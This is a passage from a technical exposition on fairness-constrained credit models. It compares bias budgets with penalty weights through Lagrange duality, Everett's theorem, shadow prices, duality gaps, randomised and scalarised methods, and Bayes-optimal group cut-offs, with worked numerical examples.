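Such failures cannot occur if L and B are convex, the average of any two permitted parameter settings is also permitted, and at least one model has a bias strictly below b. The last requirement is Slater's condition. Then some μ ≥ 0 exists for which the best model within the budget also minimises L + μB over the entire family. Kuhn and Tucker proved an early version of this result for differentiable functions, and Boyd and Vandenberghe give the version with Slater's condition in *Convex Optimization*.

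The frontier function V provides a short proof. Under these assumptions V is convex, so a straight line of some slope −μ touches its graph at b and lies on or below the graph everywhere else:

V(b′) ≥ V(b) − μ(b′ − b) for every budget b′

Since V never rises, μ is not negative. Now take any model θ in the family. Its loss is at least V(B(θ)), the lowest loss for a budget equal to its own bias. Putting B(θ) in place of b′ gives

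L(θ) + μB(θ) ≥ V(b) + μb

The best model within the budget has a loss of V(b) and a bias of at most b, so its penalised sum is no higher than the right-hand side. No model can have a lower sum.

Slater's condition ensures that the line is not vertical. If some model has a bias below b, V is finite on both sides of b, and so is its slope at b. At the smallest feasible budget, the graph of V can become infinitely steep, leaving only a vertical line, which corresponds to no multiplier. Border (2016), in *Constrained maxima and saddlepoints*, makes this argument with the axes swapped, so the line to rule out is horizontal.

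If the family contains a constant model, whose parity gap and W₁ are zero, Slater's condition holds for every budget above zero. It always fails at b = 0, because no model has negative bias, but a multiplier can still exist there. Boyd and Vandenberghe note that linear constraints need not hold strictly, and in the example with two cut-offs a budget of zero amounts to the linear constraints 0.25 − 1.25(x + y) ≤ 0 and 0.25 − 1.25(x + y) ≥ 0. Exact parity therefore has a multiplier in the example, and 0.10 is one valid choice.

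By the theorem, the best model within the budget minimises the penalised sum, but other models may minimise it too. Ramirez and colleagues point out that the minimiser is unique if the loss is strictly convex, meaning that its graph contains no straight segments. Otherwise the lender may use the correct weight and still get a model that exceeds the budget.

Few credit models meet the convexity requirement. The cross-entropy of a logistic regression is convex in its parameters, but the parity gap on a finite set of applicants is not, because it jumps whenever an applicant's score crosses the cut-off. A neural network's loss is not convex either. Franks and Miroshnikov acknowledge that their penalised problem is in general non-convex, so the KKT conditions alone do not justify their switch from a budget to a weight. Much of the justification comes from a theorem that goes the other way, from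 a weight to a budget.

### From a weight to a budget: Everett's theorem

Hugh Everett published the theorem in 1963 in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*. Applied to bias, it means that any model minimising L + ωB also has the lowest loss among models whose bias is no greater than its own, so it solves the constrained problem when the budget is set to its bias.

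For the proof, let θ* minimise L + ωB, and let θ be any model with B(θ) ≤ B(θ*). Since θ* has the lowest penalised sum,

L(θ*) + ωB(θ*) ≤ L(θ) + ωB(θ)

Rearranging gives

L(θ*) ≤ L(θ) − ω(B(θ*) − B(θ)) ≤ L(θ)

The last step holds because neither ω nor the difference in bias is negative. The argument does not use gradients, convexity or continuity, so it applies to logistic regressions, to decision trees and to a list of twenty models that a lender has already trained. Falk (1967), in *Theory of Lagrange Multipliers for Constrained Optimization Problems*, gives essentially the same proof.

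When ω is positive, the proof also shows that no model dominates θ*. If θ is strictly less biased than θ*, the last inequality is strict, so θ has a higher loss. With ω = 0 this can fail, because the lender may pick the more biased of two models with equal loss.

A similar result holds when training is imperfect. Suppose training stops at a model whose penalised sum is within δ of the lowest possible. Adding δ to the right-hand side of the first inequality shows that this model's loss is within δ of the lowest possible loss at its own level of bias, whatever the weight. For a neural network, however, the developer usually does not know δ, and if training settles in a poor local minimum, the model may be far from the frontier.

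Everett called the method "fail-safe" because any solution it finds is a true solution, but he accepted that it may not find one for every problem. *A Note on the "Fail-Safe" Properties of the "Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method"*, a letter to the same journal, objected that even in simple problems with a non-convex objective, the solutions for different multipliers could not be combined into a reasonable approximation to the one required. This does not contradict the theorem, in which the weight determines the budget, but it matters to users who have a particular budget in mind.

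Brooks and Geoffrion (1966), in *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming*, state that a minimiser of L + ωB solves the problem for a budget b if its bias is exactly b, or if ω = 0 and its bias is at most b. These conditions are feasibility and complementary slackness, but they require a true minimum of L + ωB rather than only a zero gradient. They warn that for many practical problems no weight satisfies the conditions, though some weight may come close enough to be useful. In the example with two cut-offs, the lender can always find a weight that satisfies them. A weight of 0.06 gives a gap of exactly 0.10, so no pair of cut-offs with a gap of 0.10 or less has an error rate below 29.2%.

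### The multiplier as a shadow price

The touching line from the convexity proof also shows what the multiplier measures. Take a budget b′ slightly above b and divide the inequality by b′ − b, which is positive:

(V(b′) − V(b)) / (b′ − b) ≥ −μ

For b′ slightly below b, the divisor is negative and the inequality reverses, so the same ratio is at most −μ. If V has a slope at b, both ratios approach it as b′ approaches b. The slope must then be at least −μ and at most −μ, which leaves

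μ = −V′(b)

In the running example the slope of V is −0.4(0.25 − b), which matches the multiplier found from stationarity.

Economists call this number a shadow price, the value of one more unit of a limited resource. Kuhn and Tucker interpreted their multipliers as prices for the raw materials of production. In Kalman and Hoy's example, a consumer with an income of 60 and a multiplier of 20 would gain about 20 units of utility from one more unit of income. For the lender, the limited resource is permitted bias, and the shadow price is measured in wrong decisions, whose monetary value would have to be estimated separately. At a budget of 0.10, the shadow price is 0.06, so cutting the gap by one percentage point lowers accuracy by about 0.06 percentage points, or 6 more wrong decisions per 10,000 applicants.

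The multiplier gives the exact effect of a budget change only when the change is very small. Tightening the budget from 0.10 to 0.09 raises the error rate by 0.062 percentage points, and loosening it to 0.11 lowers the rate by 0.058. Because V lies above its tangent, the multiplier always understates the increase in error from tightening and overstates the reduction from loosening. The discrepancy can be considerable for large changes. At 0.06 per unit, the predicted increase in the error rate from moving from a gap of 0.10 to full parity is 0.6 percentage points, but the actual increase is 0.8.

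A lender with several bias budgets, perhaps one for each protected group, has a multiplier for each and can compare them to see which budget would lower the loss most if loosened slightly. *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* (2025) interprets multipliers similarly for image classifiers with an error constraint for each class, where a large multiplier suggests that the constraint adds a good deal to the model's complexity.

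The shadow price has units of loss per unit of bias, so it changes whenever either unit does. Measuring the error rate in percentage points instead of as a fraction multiplies the correct weight by 100. Replacing the error rate with cross-entropy also changes the weight, but not by a fixed factor. Ramirez and colleagues therefore argue that a weight has no meaning on its own and rarely transfers from one problem to another. In one of their experiments, a classifier's average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 weights spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average at 54% or below, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. They accept that a finer search of weights between 1 and 2.15 might have hit the target. In another experiment, where training had to set a target share of a network's parameters to zero, they needed seven training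 runs to find a suitable weight.

They also object that weights make it easy to relax a requirement unnoticed. Raising a budget from 0.10 to 0.15 is an open change of policy. Lowering a weight from 0.06 to 0.04 has the same effect in the running example, but it can pass for routine tuning. This is a good reason to state a budget when the lender has a firm limit. It is a weaker reason when there is no natural threshold and the lender just prefers less bias to more. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty may describe the problem better in that case.

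### How the bias measure changes the weight's meaning

A budget of 0.10 on the gap allows the same models as a budget of 0.01 on the squared gap, but the gap and its square behave very differently as penalties.

When the penalty is ω times the absolute gap, minimising the error rate plus the penalty moves each cut-off by ω as long as the gap is positive, which leaves a gap of 0.25 − 2.5ω. The gap reaches zero at ω = 0.10, where the cut-offs are 0.6 and 0.4. Larger weights change nothing, because moving the cut-offs further would open a gap in the other direction and raise both the penalty and the error rate. The absolute value has a corner at zero, where any slope between those of the two sides can satisfy stationarity. Weights of 0.10 and 10 therefore give the same model, with exact parity and an error rate of 30%.

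Now penalise the squared gap. Write g for the gap. By symmetry both cut-offs move by the same distance x, and stationarity gives x = 2ωg. Since g = 0.25 − 2.5x, it follows that g = 0.25 − 5ωg, and solving for g gives

g = 0.05/(0.2 + ω)

The gap shrinks as the weight grows but never reaches zero.

| Parity gap | Weight on the absolute gap | Weight on the squared gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
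| 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| 0.01 | 0.096 | 4.80 |
| 0 | 0.10 or more | none |

The squared penalty ωg² needs a weight of 0.3 to give the model that the absolute penalty gave with a weight of 0.06. Its slope is 2ωg, so near a gap of g it acts like an absolute penalty with a weight of 2ωg, which is 0.06 when g = 0.1 and ω = 0.3. As the gap approaches zero, so does this slope, but the loss added per unit of gap removed stays close to 0.10, so no finite weight can remove the gap entirely.

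The same holds for any bias measure that is smooth at a model with zero bias, provided that the model's parameters can change slightly in every direction. Bias cannot be negative, so it is at its minimum there and its gradient is zero. Stationarity of L + ωB then reduces to ∇L = 0. Unless the unbiased model satisfies this, minimising L + ωB will not produce it for any finite weight ω. Slater's 1950 paper *Lagrange Multipliers Revisited* gives a similar example, which Border works through. The task is to maximise x subject to (1 − x)² ≤ 0, which only x = 1 satisfies. For a multiplier λ > 0, the maximum of x − λ(1 − x)² is at x = 1 + 1/(2λ), which approaches 1 as λ grows but never equals it.

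A penalty is exact if a finite weight fully enforces the constraint. *A Path Algorithm for Constrained Estimation* (2011) proves that absolute-value penalties on linear equalities are exact in convex problems that satisfy Slater's condition, once the weight is large enough. *Stochastic Compositional Optimization via Hybrid Momentum Frank--Wolfe* (2026) gives the threshold for convex problems, including fairness-constrained classification: any weight above the largest multiplier is enough. In the running example, the multiplier for exact parity is 0.10, the weight at which the gap closed. The quadratic penalty is common in practice, but *Exact Reformulation and Optimization for Direct Metric Optimization in Binary Imbalanced Classification* (2025) uses an absolute-value penalty instead because the quadratic one guarantees feasibility only as the weight goes to infinity.

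An exact penalty can also enforce a budget above zero, if the lender penalises only the excess over it:

L(θ) + ρ max(0, B(θ) − b)

In the example with b = 0.10, any ρ above 0.06 gives a gap of exactly 0.10, because the corner is now at the budget instead of at zero. The lender therefore needs only an upper bound on the shadow price, whereas L + ωB requires its exact value. The drawback is that the function is not smooth at the corner, and gradient methods work best on smooth functions. The textbook chapter *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* notes that the lack of smoothness may create complications.

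Franks and Miroshnikov's framework includes both kinds of penalty. Averaging the absolute parity gap over all cut-offs gives W₁, and averaging the squared gap gives a version of the energy distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. Their energy measure also doubles the squared gap, which by itself halves the weight needed for a given model. Two lenders could therefore report weights of 0.3 and 0.06 for the same cut-offs, so comparing the lenders requires knowing each model's actual bias.

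## What changing the penalty weight traces out, and what it misses

Developers often trace a frontier by minimising L + ωB for a series of weights ω and plotting the bias and loss of each resulting model. If every minimisation is exact, a larger weight never gives a model with more bias or lower loss.

To prove this, take two weights ω₁ < ω₂. Let B₁ and L₁ be the bias and loss of a model that minimises the first sum, and B₂ and L₂ those of a model that minimises the second. Each model does at least as well as the other under its own weight:

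L₁ + ω₁B₁ ≤ L₂ + ω₁B₂

L₂ + ω₂B₂ ≤ L₁ + ω₂B₁

Adding the inequalities cancels the losses and leaves

(ω₂ − ω₁)(B₂ − B₁) ≤ 0

The first factor is positive, so B₂ ≤ B₁. The first inequality then gives L₁ ≤ L₂ − ω₁(B₁ − B₂) ≤ L₂. As with Everett's theorem, the proof needs no convexity.

This ordering lets a developer search for a weight by bisection. In the sparsity experiment of Ramirez and colleagues, 84.5% of a network's parameters stayed active at a weight of 0.001 and 25.3% at a weight of 1. They tried five weights in between, and the share fell with each increase, so the search could close in on the 50% target.

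The ordering is less reliable when training is imperfect. If each run stops within δ of the lowest possible sum, the same steps give (ω₂ − ω₁)(B₂ − B₁) ≤ 2δ. With δ = 0.001, bias could rise when it should fall, by as much as 0.02 if the weights are 0.1 apart and 0.2 if they are 0.01 apart.

### Sliding a line up to the attainable set

All pairs of bias and loss with the same penalised sum c lie on the line L = c − ωB, which has slope −ω. Increasing c raises the line without tilting it. If the line starts below the attainable set, the first models it touches have the lowest sum. With ω = 0, the line is horizontal and touches the set at the lowest loss. A larger ω makes the line steeper and moves the point of contact left, towards less biased models.

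A straight line from below cannot touch the points inside a dent in the frontier. The points it can touch, called supported points, all lie on the frontier's lower convex envelope, which is the highest convex curve that never rises above V. Where V is smooth and strictly convex, as in the example with two cut-offs for budgets between 0 and 0.25, changing the penalty weight finds every point.

At a corner of the curve, lines of many slopes touch the same point, so many weights give the same model. Exact parity is a corner in that example, so weights above 0.10 all give the exact-parity model and trace out no more of the curve.

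On a straight stretch of the frontier, many models minimise the penalised sum at the same weight. Suppose the lender sorts applicants into bands, and one band contains 10% of group 0, all with a 60% chance of repaying. Rejecting one of these people adds 0.2 expected errors. If the groups are equally large and the lender rejects a share s of the band, the parity gap falls by 0.1s and the error rate rises by 0.01s. If this way of narrowing the gap adds the least error per unit of gap closed, the frontier is a straight line of slope −0.1 until the whole band is rejected. At ω = 0.1, every s gives the same penalised sum. Just below that weight, the minimiser approves the whole band, and just above it, rejects the whole band. If the lender's bias budget requires rejecting half the band, the right weight does not determine which half to reject.

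At one value of the weight ω, the line touches the frontier on both sides of a dent. As ω passes that value, the selected model jumps from one side to the other.

### A model that no weight selects

Suppose a lender has three models, A, B and C, with the following penalised sums:

| Model | Bias | Loss | ω = 0.1 | ω = 0.2 | ω = 0.267 | ω = 0.3 | ω = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.300 | 0.320 | 0.340 | 0.353 | 0.360 | 0.380 |
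| B | 0.12 | 0.330 | 0.342 | 0.354 | 0.362 | 0.366 | 0.378 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.340 | 0.345 | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.355 | 0.360 |

None of the three dominates another. With a budget of 0.12, A is too biased and B has a lower loss than C, so B is the best model and V(0.12) = 0.330. But no weight selects B, because its sum is lower than A's only if 0.08ω > 0.03, which requires ω > 0.375, and lower than C's only if 0.07ω < 0.01, which requires ω < 0.143. A minimises the sum up to ω = 0.04/0.15 = 0.267, where it ties with C, and C minimises it for larger weights.

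With three models, the lender can read the list and pick B. But if the family contained every parameter setting of a neural network and the lender explored it only by changing the weight, the sweep would return only A and C. The lender would not learn that B exists and would have to meet the budget with C, whose loss is 0.010 higher than necessary.

### The duality gap

The sweep does still give some information about the budgets it skips. A model within the budget has B(θ) − b ≤ 0, so its loss is at least L(θ) + ω(B(θ) − b). That expression is in turn at least as large as its minimum over the whole family. Every weight therefore gives a lower bound on V(b), known as the dual function:

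d(ω) = min over θ of { L(θ) + ω(B(θ) − b) }

For b = 0.12, the values are 0.300 + 0.08ω for model A, 0.330 for model B and 0.340 − 0.07ω for model C. The lowest of the three rises along A's line until ω = 0.267, then falls along C's. Its peak, 0.3213, is the best lower bound on V(0.12) that any weight gives. The duality gap is V(0.12) minus this bound, 0.330 − 0.3213, or about 0.009. It is also the vertical distance from B down to the straight line between A and C.

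Finding the peak of d is easy even when the original problem is hard. The function is the lowest of a set of straight lines in ω, so it is concave for any family (Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro, 2024, *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*). A lender who has found only A and C, and who trusts the minimisation, knows that V(0.12) lies between 0.3213 and C's loss of 0.340. A better model within the budget could therefore lower the loss by at most 0.019.

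The gap is zero at budgets of 0.05 and 0.20, where C and A are supported points. Just below 0.20 it is almost 0.030, because A no longer meets the budget and the next best model is B.

The duality gap is much larger in Ramirez and colleagues' one-parameter example, where the loss is cos θ and the bias is sin θ. The squares of loss and bias sum to 1, so the frontier is a quarter-circle that bulges away from the origin, and all of it is one dent. Every weight below 1 gives the model with a bias of 1 and a loss of 0, every weight above 1 gives the model with a bias of 0 and a loss of 1, and the two tie at ω = 1. The sweep therefore finds only these two models out of a continuum, however many weights the lender tries. For a bias budget of 0.6, the best model has a loss of 0.8, but the straight line between the two ends gives a loss of 0.4, so the duality gap is 0.4.

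### Choosing between models by lottery

The lender can reach points on the line between A and C by randomly choosing a model for each applicant, A with probability q and C otherwise. If bias averages linearly, the mixture has a bias of 0.20q + 0.05(1 − q), which equals 0.12 when q = 0.07/0.15 ≈ 0.467. The expected loss is then 0.467 × 0.300 + 0.533 × 0.340 ≈ 0.3213, which equals the lower bound, so the duality gap has closed. The lender must draw separately for each applicant, because a single draw for everybody would have a 0.467 probability of selecting A, with a bias of 0.20.

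Under the lottery, a group's approval rate is the average of its approval rates under the two models. If A and C favour the same group, the parity gap is therefore the same average of their two gaps. If A favours group 0 by 0.20 and C favours group 1 by 0.05, the differences partly cancel and the gap is 0.067. The same reasoning applies to W₁ at every cut-off, so a lottery's bias can be lower than the average of the two models' biases but never higher.

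Averaging the models' scores would avoid the lottery, but it does not give the same guarantee. Suppose each group has two applicants. One model gives scores of 0.2 and 0.8 in both groups. Another does the same but swaps the two applicants' scores in group 1. Both models have W₁ = 0. The averaged scores are 0.2 and 0.8 in group 0 but both 0.5 in group 1, so W₁ rises to 0.3. Elenter and colleagues note that averaging is enough in convex problems, but non-convex problems require randomisation.

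They also consider randomisation impractical, because the usual algorithms draw from a long sequence of stored models, and ethically doubtful, because it makes decisions harder to explain. Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro (2025), in *AL-CoLe*, also object to storing and deploying several models. With only one budget, storage is a minor problem, since two models are enough to reach any point on the envelope.

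A more serious problem is that the decisions are hard to explain. Where A and C disagree, the draw decides the outcome, so two people with identical files can get different decisions. Nothing in a rejected applicant's file accounts for the difference, and the applicant could apply again in the hope of a better draw. Wei and Niethammer (2021) observe in *The fairness-accuracy Pareto front* that a completely random classifier is perfectly fair by almost all measures, but they would be reluctant to accept its arbitrariness and low accuracy.

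Here the lottery lowers the loss by only 0.009 compared with using B for everyone, which seems too small a gain to justify decisions that the lender cannot explain. In its defence, the lottery affects only the people on whom the models disagree, and it gives identical applicants identical chances. Any fixed cut-off also separates people who are nearly the same.

### Bending the line

Another way to reach B is to replace the weighted sum with a function whose contours are not straight. Wei and Niethammer argue that almost all methods for reducing bias during training minimise a weighted sum, and so inherit its blind spots. They propose Chebyshev scalarisation, which minimises the larger of two weighted terms:

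max { (1 − λ)L̃(θ), λB̃(θ) }, with λ between 0 and 1

Here L̃ and B̃ are the loss and bias, rescaled to run from 0 at their best to 1 at their worst. Wei and Niethammer find the two ranges by training once for accuracy alone and once for low bias alone.

The contours of this function are right angles, and their corners can reach any undominated model, including one in a dent. If λ makes the two terms equal for that model, any model with a smaller maximum would have both a lower loss and a lower bias, and would therefore dominate it.

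In the three-model example, A has a rescaled bias of 1 and a rescaled loss of 0, B has 0.467 and 0.75, and C has 0 and 1. At λ = 0.5 the maxima are 0.5 for A, 0.375 for B and 0.5 for C, so the method selects B, as it does for every λ between about 0.43 and 0.68. On the quarter-circle, the method selects the model with tan θ = (1 − λ)/λ for each λ, so it reaches the entire frontier.

The method can also return a dominated model. At λ = 0.5, B's maximum comes from its loss, so a fourth model with the same loss and a bias of 0.14 would tie with B. And λ is no easier to interpret than ω, so a lender with a particular budget still has to search for the right value.

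Wei and Niethammer tested the method with neural networks on a recidivism dataset and an income dataset, with separate tasks for race and gender on the income data. For each task they trained 1,500 networks, one for each of 15 values of λ on each of 100 splits of the data, and discarded the dominated ones. They measured bias as the estimated effect of group membership on the scores among people who, given their predictors, were about equally likely to belong to either group. The better version of the method left 44 undominated networks for income and gender, 33 for income and race, and 89 for recidivism. An adversarial method, which trains a classifier against a second network that guesses group membership from the scores, left 13, 9 and 27 respectively.

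This is weak evidence that the maximum works better than a weighted sum. The adversarial method did not target the bias measure used in the comparison. After brief initial training, its classifier was also trained on only one small batch in each of 200 rounds, while the Chebyshev networks were trained for 500 passes through the data. A sweep of L + ωB with the same bias measure would have been a better comparison. Counting undominated models is also crude, since one good model can dominate every model from another method.

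Wei and Niethammer found that the penalty method often produced dominated networks, which they attribute mainly to imperfect training. Many weights gave nearly identical networks, and evenly spaced weights tended to produce clumps of similar networks, so they spaced the weights roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale.

Boero and colleagues bend the line in a way that keeps the budget in view. They use the augmented Lagrangian, which adds a squared term to the ordinary one:

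L(θ) + λ(B(θ) − b) + α(B(θ) − b)²

Here λ is the multiplier and α controls the curvature. When a model's bias is more than λ/(2α) below the budget, the constant −λ²/(4α) replaces the two added terms, so reducing bias further does not lower the function. With b = 0.12, λ = 0.267 and α = 2, the function is 0.334 for A, 0.330 for B and 0.331 for C, so B minimises it.

Boero and colleagues prove that the augmented Lagrangian has no duality gap if the functions are continuous and bounded and the parameter settings that come close to solving the problem form a closed, bounded set. The last assumption fails for many standard networks unless the developer limits the size of the parameters, although they call the assumptions mild. In a network with ReLU units, scaling one layer up and the next one down by the same factor leaves every output unchanged, so the set of equally good settings is unbounded.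 In a test on recidivism data, their final model was about as accurate and fair as a lottery over the models from ordinary Lagrangian training.

### Why rich model families have small gaps

The dent in the three-model example is large partly because the lender has only three models. A neural network offers a continuum of models, and a line of work that Chamon and Ribeiro began in 2020 gives conditions under which its duality gap must be small. Much of a network's non-convexity comes from how its scores depend on its parameters. Cross-entropy is convex in the scores themselves, so averaging two networks' scores gives a loss no higher than the average of their losses. The family may not contain a network that produces exactly those averaged scores, but a rich family contains one that comes close.

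*Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (Chamon, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) derives a bound from this closeness. Let V̂ be the frontier function of the family's convex hull, which adds all weighted averages of the family's members. Suppose that every function in the hull differs from some model in the family by at most ν on average, and that such a difference changes the loss and the bias by at most Mν.

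Start with the hull's best function for the tighter budget b − Mν. A nearby model in the family has a bias of at most b and a loss at most Mν higher, so

V(b) ≤ V̂(b − Mν) + Mν

If the hull's problem has no duality gap, V̂ is convex and tightening the budget by Mν raises it by at most μMν, where μ is the hull's multiplier at the tighter budget. Finally, let D be the best lower bound that any weight gives for the family. Minimising over the family cannot give a lower value than minimising over the larger hull, so D is at least V̂(b). Together these steps give

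V(b) − D ≤ (1 + μ)Mν

With M = 1, μ = 0.3 and ν = 0.005, the duality gap is at most 0.0065. Tightening the budget raises μ and therefore the bound, while a richer model family lowers the bound. In practice ν is hard to determine, though Elenter and colleagues note that a network with enough neurons can make it arbitrarily small.

The bound requires some model's bias to be strictly below the budget. It also requires the hull itself to have no gap, for which Chamon and colleagues give two alternative conditions. The first is that the loss and the constrained quantities are averages, over people, of convex functions of the scores. A limit on the difference between two groups' average scores qualifies, since it amounts to two linear constraints. W₁ does not qualify, because averaging two models' scores raised it from 0 to 0.3 in the example with four applicants. The parity gap at a cut-off does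 not qualify either, and it has no finite M because a tiny change in a score can flip a decision. A lender would have to replace it with a smooth surrogate.

The second condition covers non-convex measures in classification problems. It requires that no single combination of predictor values has positive probability, and that the hull allows splicing, which means using one function for any chosen set of applicants and another for everyone else. Instead of running a lottery, a lender could use A for applicants whose income ends in 00 to 46 cents and C for the rest. If the cents are unrelated to anything else, about 47% of each group would get A, and the overall bias and loss would be close to those of the lottery. Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias (2026), in *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes*, explain that splicing makes the attainable set convex even when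 the loss and the constraints are not. Splicing avoids a random draw, but to a rejected applicant the cents would probably be no better an explanation than a lottery.

Rahimi and colleagues also show why this condition is hard to use. A family that allows splicing contains functions of unlimited complexity, too many to learn from data, while networks of a fixed size are easier to learn but do not allow splicing. Earlier guarantees relied on one fixed family for both purposes, so they include an error that no amount of data removes. Rahimi and colleagues instead use a space of smooth functions that comes arbitrarily close to one with splicing, and search more of it as the sample grows. With enough data, their method finds the best achievable loss, but the model it returns may still exceed the budget by a fixed amount. That amount is zero if the dual function has no kink at its peak. In the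 three-model example, the dual function does have a kink there, with A on one side and C on the other.

So a small duality gap does not guarantee a usable model. If B's loss were 0.3214, the gap would be less than 0.0001, but B would still lie above the line and the sweep would still jump from a bias of 0.20 to one of 0.05. Elenter and colleagues give stronger conditions that restrict such jumps. The main one is that the loss, as a function of the scores, curves upwards by at least a minimum amount everywhere, so that only one function in the hull minimises the penalised sum. There is then a limit on how far the bias of any minimiser in the family, at the best weight, can be from that of the hull's best function. This limit shrinks roughly with the square root of ν, so halving it means bringing the family about four times closer to its hull.

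They tested the prediction on recidivism data with a small neural network, limiting how much its predictions could change when a person's recorded gender or race changed. The largest violation fell by up to a factor of ten as the model became richer. But they varied richness by compressing the predictors into fewer dimensions, so the richer models also had more information about each person.

### Constraints or penalties

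Ramirez and colleagues conclude that developers should use constraints for any non-negotiable requirement. One reason they give is that a developer cannot check whether the frontier is non-convex at the budget without first solving the constrained problem.

Their experiments support a different objection, that weights take a lot of work to tune. In the classification task with the 70% target, 20 fixed weights were tried, and the one that came closest to the target gave 74% accuracy. Adjusting the weight during training hit the target with 84% accuracy. But the adjusted weight settled at 1.83, so a fixed weight of about that size would probably have worked too. The only example with models that no weight can reach is the quarter-circle, which is artificial.

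*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) studies a related problem, training one model to do several tasks. It proves that weighted sums cannot in general reach every point on the frontier, and gives necessary and sufficient conditions under which they can in models with relatively few parameters. Experiments on a real dataset agreed with the theory. This is consistent with the duality results, which guarantee small gaps only for rich families.

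The main argument for penalties is that they are easy to use, since the developer has no multipliers to update. Everett recommended trying his method first for much the same reason, saying it "succeeds in a surprising fraction of cases". Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that moderate tuning often gives an acceptable compromise, and that constrained training of neural networks can oscillate or diverge. They also concede that a model which meets its budget on the training data may exceed it on new people, though penalised models have the same weakness. Constrained runs took only about 5% longer in one of their tests and 2% longer in the other.

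A lender can combine the two approaches. It can first sweep the penalty weight, which takes little compute and shows the curve's general shape, and look for large jumps in bias between neighbouring weights. A jump may come from a dent or straight stretch in the curve, or from poor training. If the jump spans a bias budget that matters, the lender can solve the constrained problem at that budget. When the minimisation is close to exact, the lender can tell beforehand from the dual function how much this could reduce the loss.

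## Frontiers that can be solved exactly

If a lender knows each applicant's true chance of repaying and may use any decision rule, including one that depends on group membership, it can write the frontier as a formula. It can also do this for scores instead of decisions if it measures loss by squared error and bias by a squared distance between the groups' score distributions. No real lender knows the true probabilities, but the formulas show the form of the best rules and give a lower bound on the loss of any method.

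### A cut-off for each group

Write η for an applicant's true probability of repaying, and let a be the probability that the rule approves this applicant, usually 0 or 1. The applicant's expected error is then

a(1 − η) + (1 − a)η = η + a(1 − 2η)

The error rate is the average of this over all applicants. The parity gap is also an average over applicants, provided we keep its sign. Suppose the most accurate rule favours group 0, and let π₀ and π₁ be the groups' shares of all applicants. The signed gap is then group 0's approval rate minus group 1's. It equals the average of aw, where w is 1/π₀ for members of group 0 and −1/π₁ for members of group 1.

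Adding μ times the signed gap to the error rate gives the average of

η + a(1 − 2η + μw)

The lender cannot change η, and no applicant's term depends on anybody else's decision. It can therefore minimise the sum one person at a time, approving whenever the bracket is negative:

- Group 0: approve if η > 1/2 + μ/(2π₀)
- Group 1: approve if η > 1/2 − μ/(2π₁)

When the groups are the same size, each cut-off moves by μ, as in the example with two cut-offs. Otherwise, the smaller group's cut-off moves further. If group 1 makes up a tenth of applicants and μ = 0.06, the cut-offs are 0.53 for group 0 and 0.20 for group 1. One more approval in group 1 changes the gap nine times as much as one more rejection in group 0, so it justifies nine times as many expected errors. The rule therefore approves many people in the smaller group who will probably default.

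Unequal error costs barely change the form of the solution. If the lender breaks even on an applicant whose probability of repaying is c, and so weights a bad approval by c and a wrong rejection by 1 − c, the cut-offs become c + μ/π₀ and c − μ/π₁.

By Everett's theorem, a rule of this form whose signed gap is exactly b has the lowest error rate of any rule that meets the budget b. Randomising between two rules averages their error rates and their signed gaps, so V is convex and every frontier point is supported.

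*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) proves this convexity for any bias measure that is linear in the approval probabilities. It derives the cut-offs from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which identifies the most powerful statistical test with a given rate of false alarms. The lender uses a limited gap where it adds the most accuracy, just as a statistician uses a limited allowance of false alarms where it adds the most power. Lotteries are necessary only when a noticeable share of applicants fall exactly on a cut-off, and the rule may then have to approve some of them at random.

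For equal opportunity, only approvals of people who would repay count towards the gap. Let r₀ be the share of all applicants who belong to group 0 and repay, and r₁ the same for group 1. The weight w becomes η/r₀ in group 0 and −η/r₁ in group 1, and the same minimisation gives

- Group 0: approve if η > 1/(2 − μ/r₀)
- Group 1: approve if η > 1/(2 + μ/r₁)

An approval now reduces the gap only in proportion to the applicant's chance of repaying, so approving people who will probably default does less to close it. Group 1's cut-off falls as μ grows but never reaches zero. In the example with two cut-offs, closing the equal opportunity gap requires cut-offs of about 0.56 and 0.43 and gives an error rate of 29.3%, compared with 30% for full parity.

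### Finding the multiplier for a budget

To meet a given budget, the lender can again search by bisection, because the signed gap never rises as μ increases. Sharma and colleagues show that for parity the search need only run from 0 to the larger of the two group shares. In fact the smaller share is a sufficient upper limit, because group 0's advantage is gone once the rule either rejects everyone in group 0, at μ = π₀, or approves everyone in group 1, at μ = π₁. With equal groups, ten halvings narrow the range from 0.5 to about 0.0005. For equal opportunity, the upper limit is the larger of r₀ and r₁.

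Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, describe the same search with the cut-offs written as log-odds. Each step takes one pass through the applicants' scores, and the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the number of applicants. If a regulator lowers the permitted gap, the lender can therefore update two numbers without changing the model. The derivation assumes that the scores are true probabilities, so the result is less reliable when they are not.

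### When frontier rules favour lower probabilities

The parity gap treats every approval as an equal benefit, but a loan that ends in default may harm the borrower. Wilms and Heitz allow for this by assigning two values to each combination of decision and outcome, one for the decision maker and one for the person concerned. Their fairness score can be any function of the groups' average benefits, calculated over everyone in each group or only over those with a given outcome or decision. It could be the difference between two groups' average benefits or, following the philosopher John Rawls, the average benefit of the worst-off group.

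Every rule on the frontier applies one threshold to each group's success probabilities, though in some groups it may select the people below the threshold instead of those above it. The proof uses pairs of changes to a rule that together leave a group's average benefit unchanged but help the decision maker. Such a pair exists unless the rule already has a single threshold.

For scores based on everyone's average benefit, frontier rules always select from the top if a positive decision helps everyone or harms everyone. They may select from the bottom if it helps people with high probabilities and harms those with low ones, or the reverse.

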